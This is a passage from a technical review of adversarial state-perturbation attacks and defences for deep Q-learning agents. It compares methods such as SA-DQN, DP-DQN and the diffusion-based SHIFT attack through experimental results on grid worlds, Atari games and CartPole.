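The main competitors change how the agent learns but keep the greedy rule. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes each of these methods as adding a robustness term, weighted by λ, to the ordinary training loss.

- **SA-DQN** penalises the Q-network if some observation in the ε-ball would make the agent abandon the action that is best at the true state.
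- **WocaR-DQN** trains a second network to estimate how bad each action could turn out under attack, and favours actions with a good worst case.
- **Radial-DQN** calculates an upper limit on the training loss over the whole ε-ball and minimises that as well.

All of them depend on computed bounds on a network's output over the ball. Like the bounds in CARRL, these get looser as ε grows.

In later work on this family, Andam and colleagues prove that an attack within the budget can't reduce a policy's return by more than 2R/(1 − γ)² times the average change it can cause in the policy's action probabilities, where R is the largest reward in magnitude. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, that factor is 20,000. Two returns can differ by at most 200 in this case, so the bound is informative only if attacks change the probabilities by less than 1% on average. They also derive bounds that combine the SA penalty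 with the Radial or WocaR term, which helps explain why combining two of these methods works better than using one. They adjust λ automatically during training, which avoids the usual search for a good fixed value.

### Results on the continuous grid

Sun and Zheng tested BP-DQN on a ten-by-ten map with walls, where the agent moves half a unit at a time in one of eight directions. Each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the gold adds 200 and reaching the bomb subtracts 50. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so an agent that reaches neither scores −100.

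The table gives the average and standard deviation over ten episodes. The attacks all use ε = 0.5, the length of one step.

| Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 156.5 ± 90.2 | −53 ± 86 | 98.2 ± 137 | −35.9 ± 118 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 ± 140 | −100 ± 0 | −100 ± 0 | −67.8 ± 78.3 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 ± 88 | −63.2 ± 88 | −63.2 ± 88 | −63.2 ± 88 |
| Radial-DQN | −100 ± 0 | −96.1 ± 12.3 | −100 ± 0 | −100 ± 0 |
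| BP-DQN | 163 ± 26 | 176 ± 16 | 114 ± 114 | 177.2 ± 10.6 |

Under PGD and PA-AD, BP-DQN beats the undefended agent by more than 200 points, far more than chance would explain in ten episodes. Under MinBest, its lead is only 16 points, with a standard error of about 56, so the test doesn't show any advantage there. (The undefended agent has exactly the same average and spread under MinBest at ε = 0.1, which may be a copying error.)

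The regularization methods are weak baselines here because they do badly even without an attack. Sun and Zheng trained SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN with the default settings from the original papers, so poor tuning may explain some of the failure. A more fundamental problem is that SA-DQN is trained to keep the same action throughout the ε-ball, while on this map the right action can change within half a unit, as it does for the robot near the doorway. BP-DQN doesn't need neighbouring states to share an action if it can identify the true state from its history.

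### Results in Pong and Freeway

The tests of DP-DQN used two Atari games, Pong and Freeway. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. In Freeway, the agent scores by crossing a busy road, and always moving forward earns about 21. The test scores are again averages over ten episodes.

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 15/255 | PA-AD, 1/255 | PA-AD, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −18.2 | −21 |
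| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −20.8 | 21 | −20 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21 | 21 | −21 | 21 | −21 |
| Pong | Radial-DQN | 21 | 21 | −21 | 21 | −19 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 31.2 | 21.6 | 24.9 | 21.6 |
| Freeway | Radial-DQN | 33.4 | 33.4 | 21.6 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
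| Freeway | DP-DQN-O | 28.8 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| Freeway | DP-DQN-F | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.7 | 30.8 | 28.9 |

At 1/255 there is little reason to use a diffusion model, because Radial-DQN gets a perfect score in Pong and the best scores in Freeway, and runs much faster. At 15/255, the regularization methods lose almost every point in Pong, while both versions of DP-DQN still win easily. WocaR-DQN's 21.6 in Freeway is not very impressive, because Sun and Zheng found that this agent had learned to move forward regardless of what it saw.

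DP-DQN loses some performance when nobody is attacking, about a point in Pong. In Freeway, the slow version scores 15% less than an ordinary DQN and the fast version 8% less. Sun and Zheng suggest that no single fixed policy can be best against every kind of attack.

Differences in tuning and training complicate the comparison at 15/255. DP-DQN used the same Q-network in every Atari test, trained at a budget of only 1/255, so training didn't require knowing the attacker's budget. But the researchers changed the cleaning settings between tests. For DP-DQN-F in Pong, the added noise ranged from 1/255 to 10/255 and the number of reverse steps from one to four, depending on both the attack and its budget. A deployed agent wouldn't know which attack it was facing. This is less of a problem for DP-DQN-O, which could always use 30 reverse steps, since extra steps didn't lower its score in Freeway.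 The Radial-DQN scores come from its developers' pretrained models, which may not have been prepared for such a large budget.

### Pessimism helped on the grid but hardly in Pong

Sun and Zheng also tested each half of the defence separately. "Maximin only" is the memoryless version, which searches random samples from the ε-ball. "Belief only" gives an ordinary DQN a single predicted or cleaned state, and the DQN takes the greedy action for that state.

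| Variant | Grid, PGD at 0.5 | Pong, PA-AD at 15/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin only | −71 ± 91 | −21 ± 0 |
| Belief only | 45.7 ± 134 | 18.8 ± 1.6 |
| Both | 176 ± 16 | 19.3 ± 0.8 |

On the grid, combining the maximin rule with the belief scores 130 points more than the belief alone, a difference of about three standard errors. In Pong, the combination adds half a point, which is less than the standard error. An ordinary DQN given images cleaned by a diffusion model does practically as well as the complete DP-DQN, so the Pong result is evidence for cleaning images but provides almost no evidence about the maximin rule.

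Even in the grid result, the source of the gain is unclear. Going from "belief only" to the full method changes the Q-network, the number of candidates and the decision rule at once, and any of these could explain the gain. Venkatesh and colleagues took up this problem in 2026.

### Were the attacks aimed at the defence?

The attacker that Sun and Zheng simulate in training is weaker than the one they assume. In the pseudocode for both methods, the simulated attacker looks for the observation that would most harm a greedy agent with the same Q-network, and it ignores the belief set and the maximin rule.

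The description of the tests doesn't settle whether the attacks targeted the complete defence. PGD minimises Q(s, π(s̃)), the true-state value of the action the agent takes, but Sun and Zheng don't say whether π means the greedy rule or the complete defence. MinBest lowers the probability of the best action, calculated directly from the Q-values, so as defined it targets the Q-network. A gradient attack on all of DP-DQN-O at 15/255 would have to calculate gradients through 30 random cleaning steps and a minimum over four images, and Sun and Zheng don't describe such an attack.

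PA-AD learns by interacting with its victim, so in principle it could find weaknesses in the whole defence, but it may not have been trained well enough to do so. An optimal attacker would do at least as well as PGD, a much simpler attack. Against an undefended DQN in Pong at 1/255, however, PA-AD reduced the agent's score to −18.2, while PGD reduced it to −21.

An attack that exploits the agent's belief can do far more damage. On the five-by-five grid, Venkatesh and colleagues found that an exact version of the method averaged a return of −159 against attackers that couldn't see the belief set and −435 against attackers that could. The 2024 scores therefore show that attacks on a Q-network often fail when a belief model sits in front of it, but not how BP-DQN or DP-DQN would do against the strongest attack within ε.

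Ten episodes are also too few to conclude much about training. The spreads in the tables measure how much the score varied between episodes, but Sun and Zheng don't report how much it varied between separately trained agents.

The defence also did much worse on the grid when it was trained without a clean environment. Sun and Zheng kept 30 clean episodes for the belief model, then trained the rest of BP-DQN on observations that a PGD attacker had altered by up to 0.1. Its score without an attack fell from 163 to 102. Under PGD at 0.5 it fell from 176 to 56, and under PA-AD at 0.5 from 177 to 13. Sun and Zheng call the loss small, which is fair for Freeway, where DP-DQN-F dropped by about a point or two in most tests, but not for the grid.

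### Training time and speed

Sun and Zheng ran everything on one desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card. The training times for their own methods include training the belief or diffusion model and the initial DQN.

| Task | Agent | Training (hours) | Frames per second when deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | SA-DQN | 3 | 607 |
| Grid | WocaR-DQN | 3.5 | 721 |
| Grid | BP-DQN | 9.1 | 192 |
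| Pong | SA-DQN | 38 | 502 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 50 | 635 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 49.5 | 6.6 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 43 | 93 |

DP-DQN takes about as long to train as its competitors, and the diffusion model accounts for only about an hour of that. Once trained, however, DP-DQN-O processes only 6.6 frames per second, or about 150 milliseconds per frame, compared with 2 milliseconds for SA-DQN. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about two metres in 150 milliseconds. The distilled version is 14 times faster than DP-DQN-O but still more than five times slower than SA-DQN.

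### Why cleaning works against pixel noise

Purification relies on pixel noise producing images that never occur in the game. Pong has a white bar with a brightness of 236 in every frame. An attack with a budget of 15/255 can turn it into a mottled strip with values from 221 to 251. The diffusion model has learned what real frames look like, so it can restore the bar.

The attack also leaves the important information intact. Two images within 15/255 of the same observation can differ by at most 30 brightness levels at any pixel, and moving a bright ball across a dark background usually changes some pixels by much more than that. An exact belief set restricted to real Pong frames would often contain only one image, even without any history. In this sense the Atari tests are easier than the grid, despite having thousands of times as many dimensions. The agent struggles mainly because its Q-network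 performs poorly on noisy images, and removing the noise solves most of the problem.

A false position on the grid looks as normal as the true one, so a diffusion model has nothing to remove and the agent has to use its history instead. Sun and Zheng expected DP-DQN to do worse on the grid for this reason. They also pointed out in 2024 that an attacker who could change the meaning of a game image would call for a stronger defence, perhaps one that combined purification with history.

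### The 2025 attack that changes what the image means

Sun and Zheng themselves helped to build such an attack, SHIFT, introduced in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025). SHIFT uses a diffusion model to create false images rather than clean them. It can delete a pedestrian from a car's camera view or add a car to the road in Freeway.

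The attacker first trains a diffusion model and an autoencoder on clean play. The diffusion model generates the next frame from the last four frames and actions. The autoencoder reconstructs ordinary frames well and strange ones badly. During the attack, SHIFT builds each false image in five denoising steps and makes two corrections along the way.

1. It changes the image in the direction that makes the victim choose a worse action, s̃ ← s̃ − Γ∇Q(s, π(s̃)), where Γ sets the strength of the push and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. The action is chosen from the false image, but Q is its value at the true state.
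2. It changes the image again to reduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which keeps it looking like a real frame.

The attacker needs a new diffusion model for each game but not for each victim. It also needs the true state at every step, as in the standard attack model, and access to the victim's policy and defences. Generating an image takes about 0.2 seconds, ten times as long as PGD takes.

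SHIFT comes in two forms. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so most of the scene stays correct and only an object or two changes. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames it has shown, so it builds up an imaginary episode. For example, it can make a driver believe the car has passed a crossing that it is still approaching.

The next table gives average scores over ten runs with an attack at every step. AirSim is a driving simulator. CAR-DQN is a newer regularization method. The DMBP defence uses a diffusion model and the recent history to restore each observation before an ordinary policy acts on it.

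| Defence | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DQN) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
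| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scores 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim. DP-DQN, which had won Pong comfortably under every pixel-noise attack, now loses almost every point. In Freeway, SHIFT-I cuts its score to 10.6, about half of what an agent would earn by always moving forward.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues repeated the older attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway. At a budget of 15/255, PGD and PA-AD both left the agent's score at 29.0. PGD changed the agent's action on only 3.2% of steps and PA-AD on 10.3%, compared with 51.4% for SHIFT-I.

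An attack can go beyond the ε-ball without breaking these defences. Rotating the whole screen by one degree changes many pixels by more than 15 levels, yet DP-DQN still scored 27.2 in Freeway. In Pong, DMBP scored 20 against blurred images, and 20 against three-degree rotations once its diffusion model had been trained on rotated images. A good cleaning model can undo these changes because they leave the ball in the same place relative to the paddles, whereas SHIFT moves it.

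When SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the steps, those where the gap between the best and worst actions was large, DP-DQN's score fell to −9.2 in Pong, but it still scored 28.0 in Freeway. SHIFT-I at the same rate cut DP-DQN's scores to −21.0 and 7.4. But SHIFT-I also sends generated frames between attacks to maintain the illusion, so the agent sees false images on far more than a quarter of the steps.

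### What SHIFT means for the ε-ball

SHIFT undermines the reason for choosing a small ε, though it doesn't contradict Theorem 1 or the soundness proof, because its images lie outside the ε-ball. Sun and Zheng justified the limit partly by saying that an attacker needs to avoid detection, but a small limit on every pixel is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Changing all 7,056 pixels by 15/255 produces a total Euclidean change of about 4.9. Changing 40 pixels by 100/255, enough to draw or erase a small object, produces a change of only about 2.5 but can reverse the right decision.

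The detection tests support this. Sun and colleagues tried two detectors in Freeway that look for unusual changes from one frame to the next. Both caught PGD, MinBest and PA-AD at 15/255, but neither caught SHIFT. A third detector, which recognises images made by diffusion models, flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames but less than 5% of SHIFT's. However, none of these detectors had been trained on SHIFT's output. An attack presented as undetectable should be tested against detectors designed to find it, just as a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works.

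SHIFT-I beat DMBP almost as badly as it beat DP-DQN in Pong, which suggests that adding recent history to a cleaning model won't be enough. An exact belief set might at least have detected the attack. If SHIFT-O erases a nearby car, no frame within 15/255 of the false image contains the car, and the car can't have vanished since the previous frame, so the belief set would be empty. SHIFT-I is harder to detect because its frames follow from one another. But it generates each frame without using the victim's last action, which gives it more freedom to mislead. An agent that moved forward could see a frame that only makes sense if it had stayed where it was. The two frame-to-frame detectors ignore the agent's actions, so they can't detect this contradiction.

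## Does the protection come from training or from the decision rule?

Sun and Zheng's method uses the worst case twice, in the Bellman target during training and in the maximin rule when the agent acts. Their ablation changed both at once, so it didn't show which one protects the agent. In 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues, including Sun and Zheng, set out to separate their effects.

The answer affects how much computation the defence needs. If pessimistic training makes the Q-function itself robust, the deployed agent can drop its belief set and take the greedy action, which is much faster. If the protection comes from the maximin rule, the agent has to update and search a belief set at every step, but the special training may be unnecessary. Anyone could then add the rule to an ordinary DQN, as Everett and colleagues did with CARRL.

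### Two Q-functions, two rules

Venkatesh and colleagues trained two Q-functions for each task, both starting from the same ordinary Q-function. The two training runs differed only in the training target. In both, a simulated attacker falsified the observations and the agent chose its actions with the maximin rule.

- **The pessimistic Q-function** learned from a worst-case target, as in the full method.
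- **The greedy-target Q-function** learned from the ordinary Q-learning target. When the deployed agent also acts greedily, the researchers call this method PB-GT, for "pessimistic behavior, greedy target".

They then tested each Q-function with both the maximin rule and the greedy rule, which gives four agents.

Comparing the two decision rules on one Q-function isolates the effect of the rule, because nothing else changes. Comparing the two Q-functions under one rule is a less clean test of the training target, because the agent acts on its current Q-values during training, so agents trained with different targets start to visit different states. For example, if the pessimistic target makes the area around the bomb look so bad that the agent stops going there, the agent's values for that area stop improving. Any later difference in performance could then come from the target or from this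 lack of practice. Q-learning can learn from recorded steps, so training both Q-functions on the same recording would remove the problem, but Venkatesh and colleagues didn't try this.

In theory, PB-GT should be about as easy to attack as ordinary Q-learning. It uses the ordinary target, which leads to the ordinary optimal Q-function however the agent gathers its data, as long as γ is below 1 and the agent visits every state often enough. Training under attack can then change only how much practice the agent gets in each state.

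### Results on the five-by-five grid

The main experiment used the five-by-five grid with the gold and the bomb, where the attacker can report the true cell or a neighbouring one. The researchers repeated it with 500 random seeds, training a new version of each agent each time. Every version started with 2,000 episodes of ordinary Q-learning, and the two special Q-functions were then trained for 500 more under attack. Each test consisted of 100 episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

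The researchers trained 21 attackers and then froze them. Fifteen saw only the true cell, and six also saw the agent's belief set. The "worst of 22" is the lowest of an agent's 22 average returns, one against each attacker and one without an attacker. The test without an attacker is included because an attacker can always choose to report the true cell.

| Q-function | Rule when deployed | No attacker | Matched attackers | Worst of 22 |
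|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | greedy | 7.35 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | maximin (full method) | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Greedy-target | maximin | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Greedy-target | greedy (PB-GT) | 7.45 | −564 | −950 |

"Matched" attackers are the three trained against the same combination of Q-function and decision rule. For the two maximin agents, the matched attackers see the belief set.

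In the worst of the 22 conditions, the maximin rule beat the greedy rule on 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic Q-function and on 76.4% with the greedy-target one. When both agents used the maximin rule, the pessimistic Q-function beat the greedy-target one on 65.4% of seeds.

These percentages give a more favorable impression than the returns do. An agent that wanders until the time limit scores about −1,000, and one that reaches the gold usually scores about 7. An average of −976 therefore means that roughly 98% of episodes time out, and −744 means that roughly 75% do. With the greedy-target Q-function, the maximin rule reduces the share of episodes that time out from about 95% to about 85%, so the agent still fails in most of them.

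PB-GT did about as badly as ordinary Q-learning, as the theory suggests. Its matched average was 48 points higher, but this is well below the standard deviation across the three attackers trained against each agent, which was 102 points for PB-GT and 158 for ordinary Q-learning. In the worst of 22, the two agents tied on 75% of seeds. Training under attack therefore did little for an agent that still learned and acted greedily.

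### The agent fails when nobody attacks

With no attacker, ordinary Q-learning scores 7.35, so it reaches the gold in fewer than four steps on average. The full method scores −687. On 268 of the 500 seeds, the full method did worse with no attacker than in any of the other 21 conditions.

The main problem arises when the maximin rule searches a belief set that contains several cells, rather than from the Q-function. When the same agents took the greedy action at the true cell, their median return was 7.09, although a few failed badly enough to lower the average to −15.

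In a log of 50 seeds, the belief contained 3.64 cells on average without an attack, and 69.7% of episodes timed out. A neighbourhood on this grid contains five cells, or fewer at the edges, for an average of 4.2. The agent's history therefore ruled out very little. As in the open corridor, correct readings don't narrow the belief when the agent is away from the walls.

A single false reading can narrow the belief a lot. If the attacker reports the cell above the true one after a run of correct readings, only those two cells remain. In the log, the average belief fell to 2.53 cells under attack. This helps explain why the full method averaged −159 against attackers that couldn't see its belief, far better than it did without an attack.

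Venkatesh and colleagues don't describe what the agent does in the episodes that time out, but it could get stuck pushing against a wall. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Suppose it is beside the left wall and might be in any of three cells along that wall. If every useful move looks risky from one of the three, the least bad choice may be to push against the wall. The next correct reading then allows the same three cells, so the agent makes the same move again until time runs out.

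The researchers suggest that the loss is so large because the attack budget is large for such a small map. A budget of one cell is a fifth of the grid's width, and many neighbourhoods include a cell next to the bomb. They say that they have not tested this explanation and that a larger grid would check it. Their sweep of budgets on a continuous version of the grid weakly supports it. With no attacker, the maximin agent averaged −3 at a budget of 0.25, but −21 and −11 at the two largest budgets, 0.4 and 0.5. That sweep had only three seeds, and the scores varied a lot.

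A budget is hard to judge by its size alone, because the harm an error does depends on which measurement it affects. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, shifted one reading at a time for a simulated hopping robot that normally earns a reward of 3,548. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angle made no real difference, but adding the same amount to its angular velocity cut the reward to 415. They also point out that a budget that suits one environment may not suit another. A larger grid would therefore be a fair test of the explanation only if nothing but its size changed.

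### Attackers that see the belief

The six belief-aware attackers are a first attempt at the problem Sun and Zheng left open in 2024. Each is a small neural network that receives the true cell and a list of 25 ones and zeros showing which cells the agent still considers possible.

Seeing the agent's belief helps the attacker because the effect of a false reading depends on what the agent already believes. Suppose the agent has narrowed its position down to the true cell and the one above it. Reporting the cell below would rule out the cell above and show the agent where it is, while reporting the cell above would leave both candidates possible. An attacker that can't see the belief can't tell which report would help the agent.

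| Q-function with the maximin rule | Attackers that don't see the belief | Attackers that see it |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (full method) | −159 | −435 |
| Greedy-target | −352 | −611 |

The weaker test made both agents look more than 250 points better. Anyone testing a defence that uses memory should give the attacker access to that memory, or at least to the observations and actions that produced it.

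The belief-aware attackers are still far from optimal. The full method averaged −435 against them, but it would have averaged −687 if they had always reported the truth, which they could have done at every step. They had trained against only three versions of the agent, and the researchers then reused them on all 500, so they may have learned tactics that don't carry over. Therefore, −435 is a poor estimate of how the full method would do against a competent attacker, and even −744 is only an upper limit on its return against the best possible attack.

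The full method averages −496 when the worst case covers only the fifteen attackers that can't see the belief. Adding the test without an attacker lowers this to −719, and then adding the belief-aware attackers lowers it to −744. The belief-aware attackers mattered more for the greedy-target Q-function with the maximin rule, where one of them was the sole worst condition on 293 seeds, compared with 159 for the test without an attacker.

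A more systematic approach is to solve the game for both sides. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, give the first algorithm for finding near-optimal strategies when both agent and attacker can use the whole history. They split each time step in two, so that the attacker first picks an observation and the agent then acts. This turns the problem into a game where only one player sees the true state, and a solver for that type of game already exists.

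Kaplowitz and colleagues also prove that, even if the agent uses its history, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. Their algorithm therefore requires the probability of each starting state. They ran it on small games that they could check by hand and on stretches of Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead. Nobody has yet used the algorithm to measure how far the learned attackers on the five-by-five grid fall short.

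### How much does each part contribute?

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that the maximin rule provides most of the robustness and that the pessimistic target adds a smaller gain. Their win rates on the five-by-five grid support this, but the average returns are less clear.

In the worst of 22 cases, the full method averages −744, which is 206 points better than PB-GT's −950. How much of that gain is due to the maximin rule and how much to the pessimistic Q-function depends on which is introduced first. Switching PB-GT to the maximin rule gains 102 points, and then switching to the pessimistic Q-function gains another 104. If the Q-function is switched first, the score drops by 25 points, and then switching the rule gains 231.

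The protection seems to come from training and the decision rule together. The worst-case training target estimates the return an agent will get if it keeps acting cautiously, so its values are a poor guide for an agent that acts greedily. That would explain why pessimistic training helps only when the agent also uses the maximin rule.

Results against matched attackers are even less favourable to the maximin rule on its own. With the greedy-target Q-function, the maximin rule averaged −611 and the greedy rule −564. The comparison is fair even though only the maximin agent faced attackers that could see its belief, because a greedy agent has no belief to exploit. The 47-point gap is small compared with the variation between attackers, so this test found no benefit from the maximin rule alone. With the pessimistic Q-function, switching from the greedy rule to the maximin rule gained 255 points.

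Venkatesh and colleagues tested the ordinary Q-function with the maximin rule only on CartPole, though a test on this grid would have helped. The greedy-target Q-function is a reasonable substitute, since it learned from the same kind of target. The experiments with continuous states provide clearer evidence.

### Beliefs stored as interval boxes

On the tasks with continuous states, Venkatesh and colleagues update the agent's box-shaped beliefs with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers and returns a range guaranteed to contain the answer.

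Suppose a cart is between 1.00 and 1.10 metres along a track and is moving right at between 0.5 and 0.6 metres per second. After 0.02 seconds, its position is between 1.00 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.010 metres and 1.10 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.112 metres. If the next reading is 1.03 metres and the attack budget is 0.05, the true position must also be between 0.98 and 1.08 metres. The new range for the position is the overlap, 1.010 to 1.08 metres.

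The box is sound, meaning that it contains the true state, but it can also contain impossible states because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities are related. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then x − x must be 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives −1 to 1.

To apply the maximin rule, the agent checks a few regularly spaced points in the box, nine on the continuous grid and 16 on CartPole. Even if the box is sound, its worst state may lie between these points. The agent then overestimates the worst-case value and may take a risk that the true minimum would have ruled out. On CartPole, the researchers also tried a version that calculates a lower bound over the entire box, much as CARRL does. It scored the same as the 16-point version in every test they report for both.

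### The continuous grid

The continuous grid is a 5 by 5 square. Each move covers 0.5, and the attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.25. A second bomb sits next to the gold, and a barrier forces the agent through a gap. Episodes last at most 100 steps. The table gives averages over ten seeds, with each agent using the decision rule it would use when deployed.

| Condition | Ordinary DQN | Full method, box | Full method, no memory | PB-GT |
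|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.6 | 4.6 |
| Random noise | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| PGD, ten steps | 4.1 | 4.0 | −2.9 | 4.1 |
| Matched search | −20.8 | 2.0 | −26.0 | −16.1 |
| Matched learned attacker | −18.1 | 1.3 | −28.2 | −14.1 |

The matched search tries 32 false observations at each step and picks the one that makes the agent choose the worst action under its actual rule. The full method with a box beat the ordinary DQN on all ten seeds against both matched attackers, and it lost very little without an attack.

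PGD changed the ordinary agent's preferred action in 28% of the states the agent visited, but the average return stayed at about 4. If the researchers had relied on PGD, they would have wrongly concluded that the ordinary DQN needed no defence.

The memoryless agent did worse than the ordinary one in every condition, partly because of its training. Without an attack, switching it to the greedy rule raised its average only to 0.6, so learning from the worst case over a whole ball had damaged the Q-function itself.

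The swap of Q-functions and rules used five of the ten seeds.

| Q-function | Rule | No attacker | Matched search | Matched learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | maximin | 2.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | 4.4 | −15.4 | −15.1 |
| Greedy-target | maximin | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Greedy-target | greedy | 4.6 | −17.0 | −17.6 |

Almost all the protection here comes from the decision rule. Switching from greedy to maximin gains at least 15 points against either attacker, and maximin comes out ahead on every seed with either Q-function. The pessimistic target adds no measurable protection. Under the maximin rule, the greedy-target Q-function did better on all five seeds, both against the learned attacker and without an attacker. Five seeds are too few to prove that pessimistic training is harmful, but these results give no reason to use it.

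The learned attackers on this grid did not observe the agent's box. Given the results on the smaller grid, the scores against them probably overstate the agent's robustness. The matched search accounts for the box, but only for the current step, so it can't plan a series of false readings that keeps the box wide.

### CartPole without any special training

On CartPole, the attacker could shift each of the four readings by up to 0.05. Venkatesh and colleagues started with ordinary DQNs that scored the maximum of 500 on every seed. They fine-tuned only the last layer of each network to produce the full method and PB-GT. They also tested the original networks without fine-tuning, adding only the box and the maximin rule.

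| Agent | No attacker | Random noise | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN, greedy | 500 | 291 | 300 |
| Full method, fine-tuned | 500 | 484 | 459 |
| PB-GT, fine-tuned | 418 | 131 | 134 |
| Ordinary DQN with maximin over the box | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Ordinary DQN with maximin over random samples from the ball | 500 | 287 | 345 |

The ordinary network with the box got a perfect score in all three conditions, although it had never trained under attack. Fine-tuning brought no gain. The fine-tuned version of the full method scored slightly lower because of one seed, where it did worse than the ordinary DQN. On another seed, its score without an attacker fell to 313 during training, and the researchers had to go back to an earlier version of the network. In every condition, PB-GT ended up worse than the network it started from.

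This is the best evidence that the maximin rule can protect an agent by itself. It also suggests that history matters, because the same network gained little from a maximin search over random samples from the ball. But the two searches choose their points differently, so history may not explain the entire gap.

The attacks were weak, though. Random search draws 32 false observations and picks the most harmful according to the Q-function, without planning ahead. A learned attacker would be a better test, but the one trained against the ordinary network with the box never made the pole fall during its training on any of the five seeds, so it had no useful signal to learn from. The researchers rightly leave this result out, since it reflects the attacker more than the defence.

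Another attacker received a reward for tilting the pole and moving the cart off centre, so that it could learn before the episode ended. The fine-tuned full method averaged 420 against this attacker, compared with 300 for the ordinary DQN and 259 for PB-GT. It beat the ordinary DQN on three seeds, but on one of these the attacker had again failed to learn. It tied on one seed and lost on the remaining one, by 100 to 335.

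The protection also weakens quickly as the budget grows. In a two-seed version of the constant-bias test, the box kept the score at 500 with a budget of 0.05. With a budget of 0.10, the score fell to 140, compared with 11 for a greedy agent. Against an attacker that chose a new bias at every step, the maximin agent scored 191 at the same budget and the greedy agent scored 500. Adding the box can therefore make a harmless attack damaging, although this result doesn't show that the greedy agent is safer, because this particular attacker was ineffective against the greedy rule.

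Every box in these experiments relied on an exact model of the environment. When Venkatesh and colleagues tried a learned belief similar to the one in BP-DQN on CartPole, the agent averaged 132 without an attacker and 11 against a matched one, while the ordinary DQN averaged 499 and 113. The researchers treat this as a failed attempt, so it doesn't show that learned beliefs can't work here. But the experiments don't support extending the CartPole result to agents that have to learn the dynamics.

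### What each decision costs

The maximin rule slows down every decision, by an amount that depends on how many points the agent searches.

| Task | Greedy (milliseconds) | Maximin (milliseconds) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid | 0.0080 | 0.0548 | 6.8 times |
| Continuous grid | 0.0352 | 0.0810 | 2.3 times |
| CartPole | 0.0337 | 1.14 | 34 times |

Even the slowest of these agents can make almost 900 decisions per second, which is fast enough for CartPole. Larger problems are harder because the number of points grows quickly. Two points along each of CartPole's four coordinates make 2⁴ = 16 points, and three along each would make 81. A robot with 20 coordinates would need more than a million points, even with only two along each.

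The study also leaves open whether the maximin rule is worth its slower decisions compared with other defences. Venkatesh and colleagues didn't test SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN or CAR-DQN, which all decide quickly because they act greedily once trained. They also didn't rerun BP-DQN's original ten-by-ten map or any Atari game.

### Using the maximin rule only some of the time

Venkatesh and colleagues propose a hybrid to reduce both the running time and the loss when nobody is attacking. The agent would use the maximin rule only when its belief is still wide, or when the best two actions have similar Q-values at the observed state. Otherwise, it would take the greedy action. They haven't tested this.

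On the five-by-five grid, the width of the belief looks like a poor signal for when to use the maximin rule. The average belief contained 3.64 cells without an attacker and 2.53 under attack. An agent that used the rule only for wide beliefs would therefore be cautious mostly when nobody was attacking, which is when caution did the most harm. It would also be more likely to act greedily under attack, which can be disastrous if two candidate cells remain and the attacker reports the wrong one.

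The attacker can also manipulate the gap between the best two actions, because the agent measures it at a state the attacker chooses. When the doorway robot is beside the wall at 2.7 metres and the attacker reports 3.2, turning appears to be worth 8 and stopping 2. Because this gap is large, the hybrid would trust the reading and turn into the wall. The agent could check whether the same action is best at every state in its belief, and skip the maximin rule only if it is. That would be safe whenever the belief is sound, but it would save little time because the agent would still have to search the belief at every step. It also wouldn't help on the grid when the candidate states have different best actions, which is when the agent gets stuck.

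## Is a set of possible states enough to act on?

An agent can work out its belief set from its full history of observations and actions, but different histories can lead to the same set. A maximin agent treats those histories alike. It needs some summary, because planning separately for every history soon becomes impossible. With four moves and 25 possible readings, ten steps allow up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ histories.

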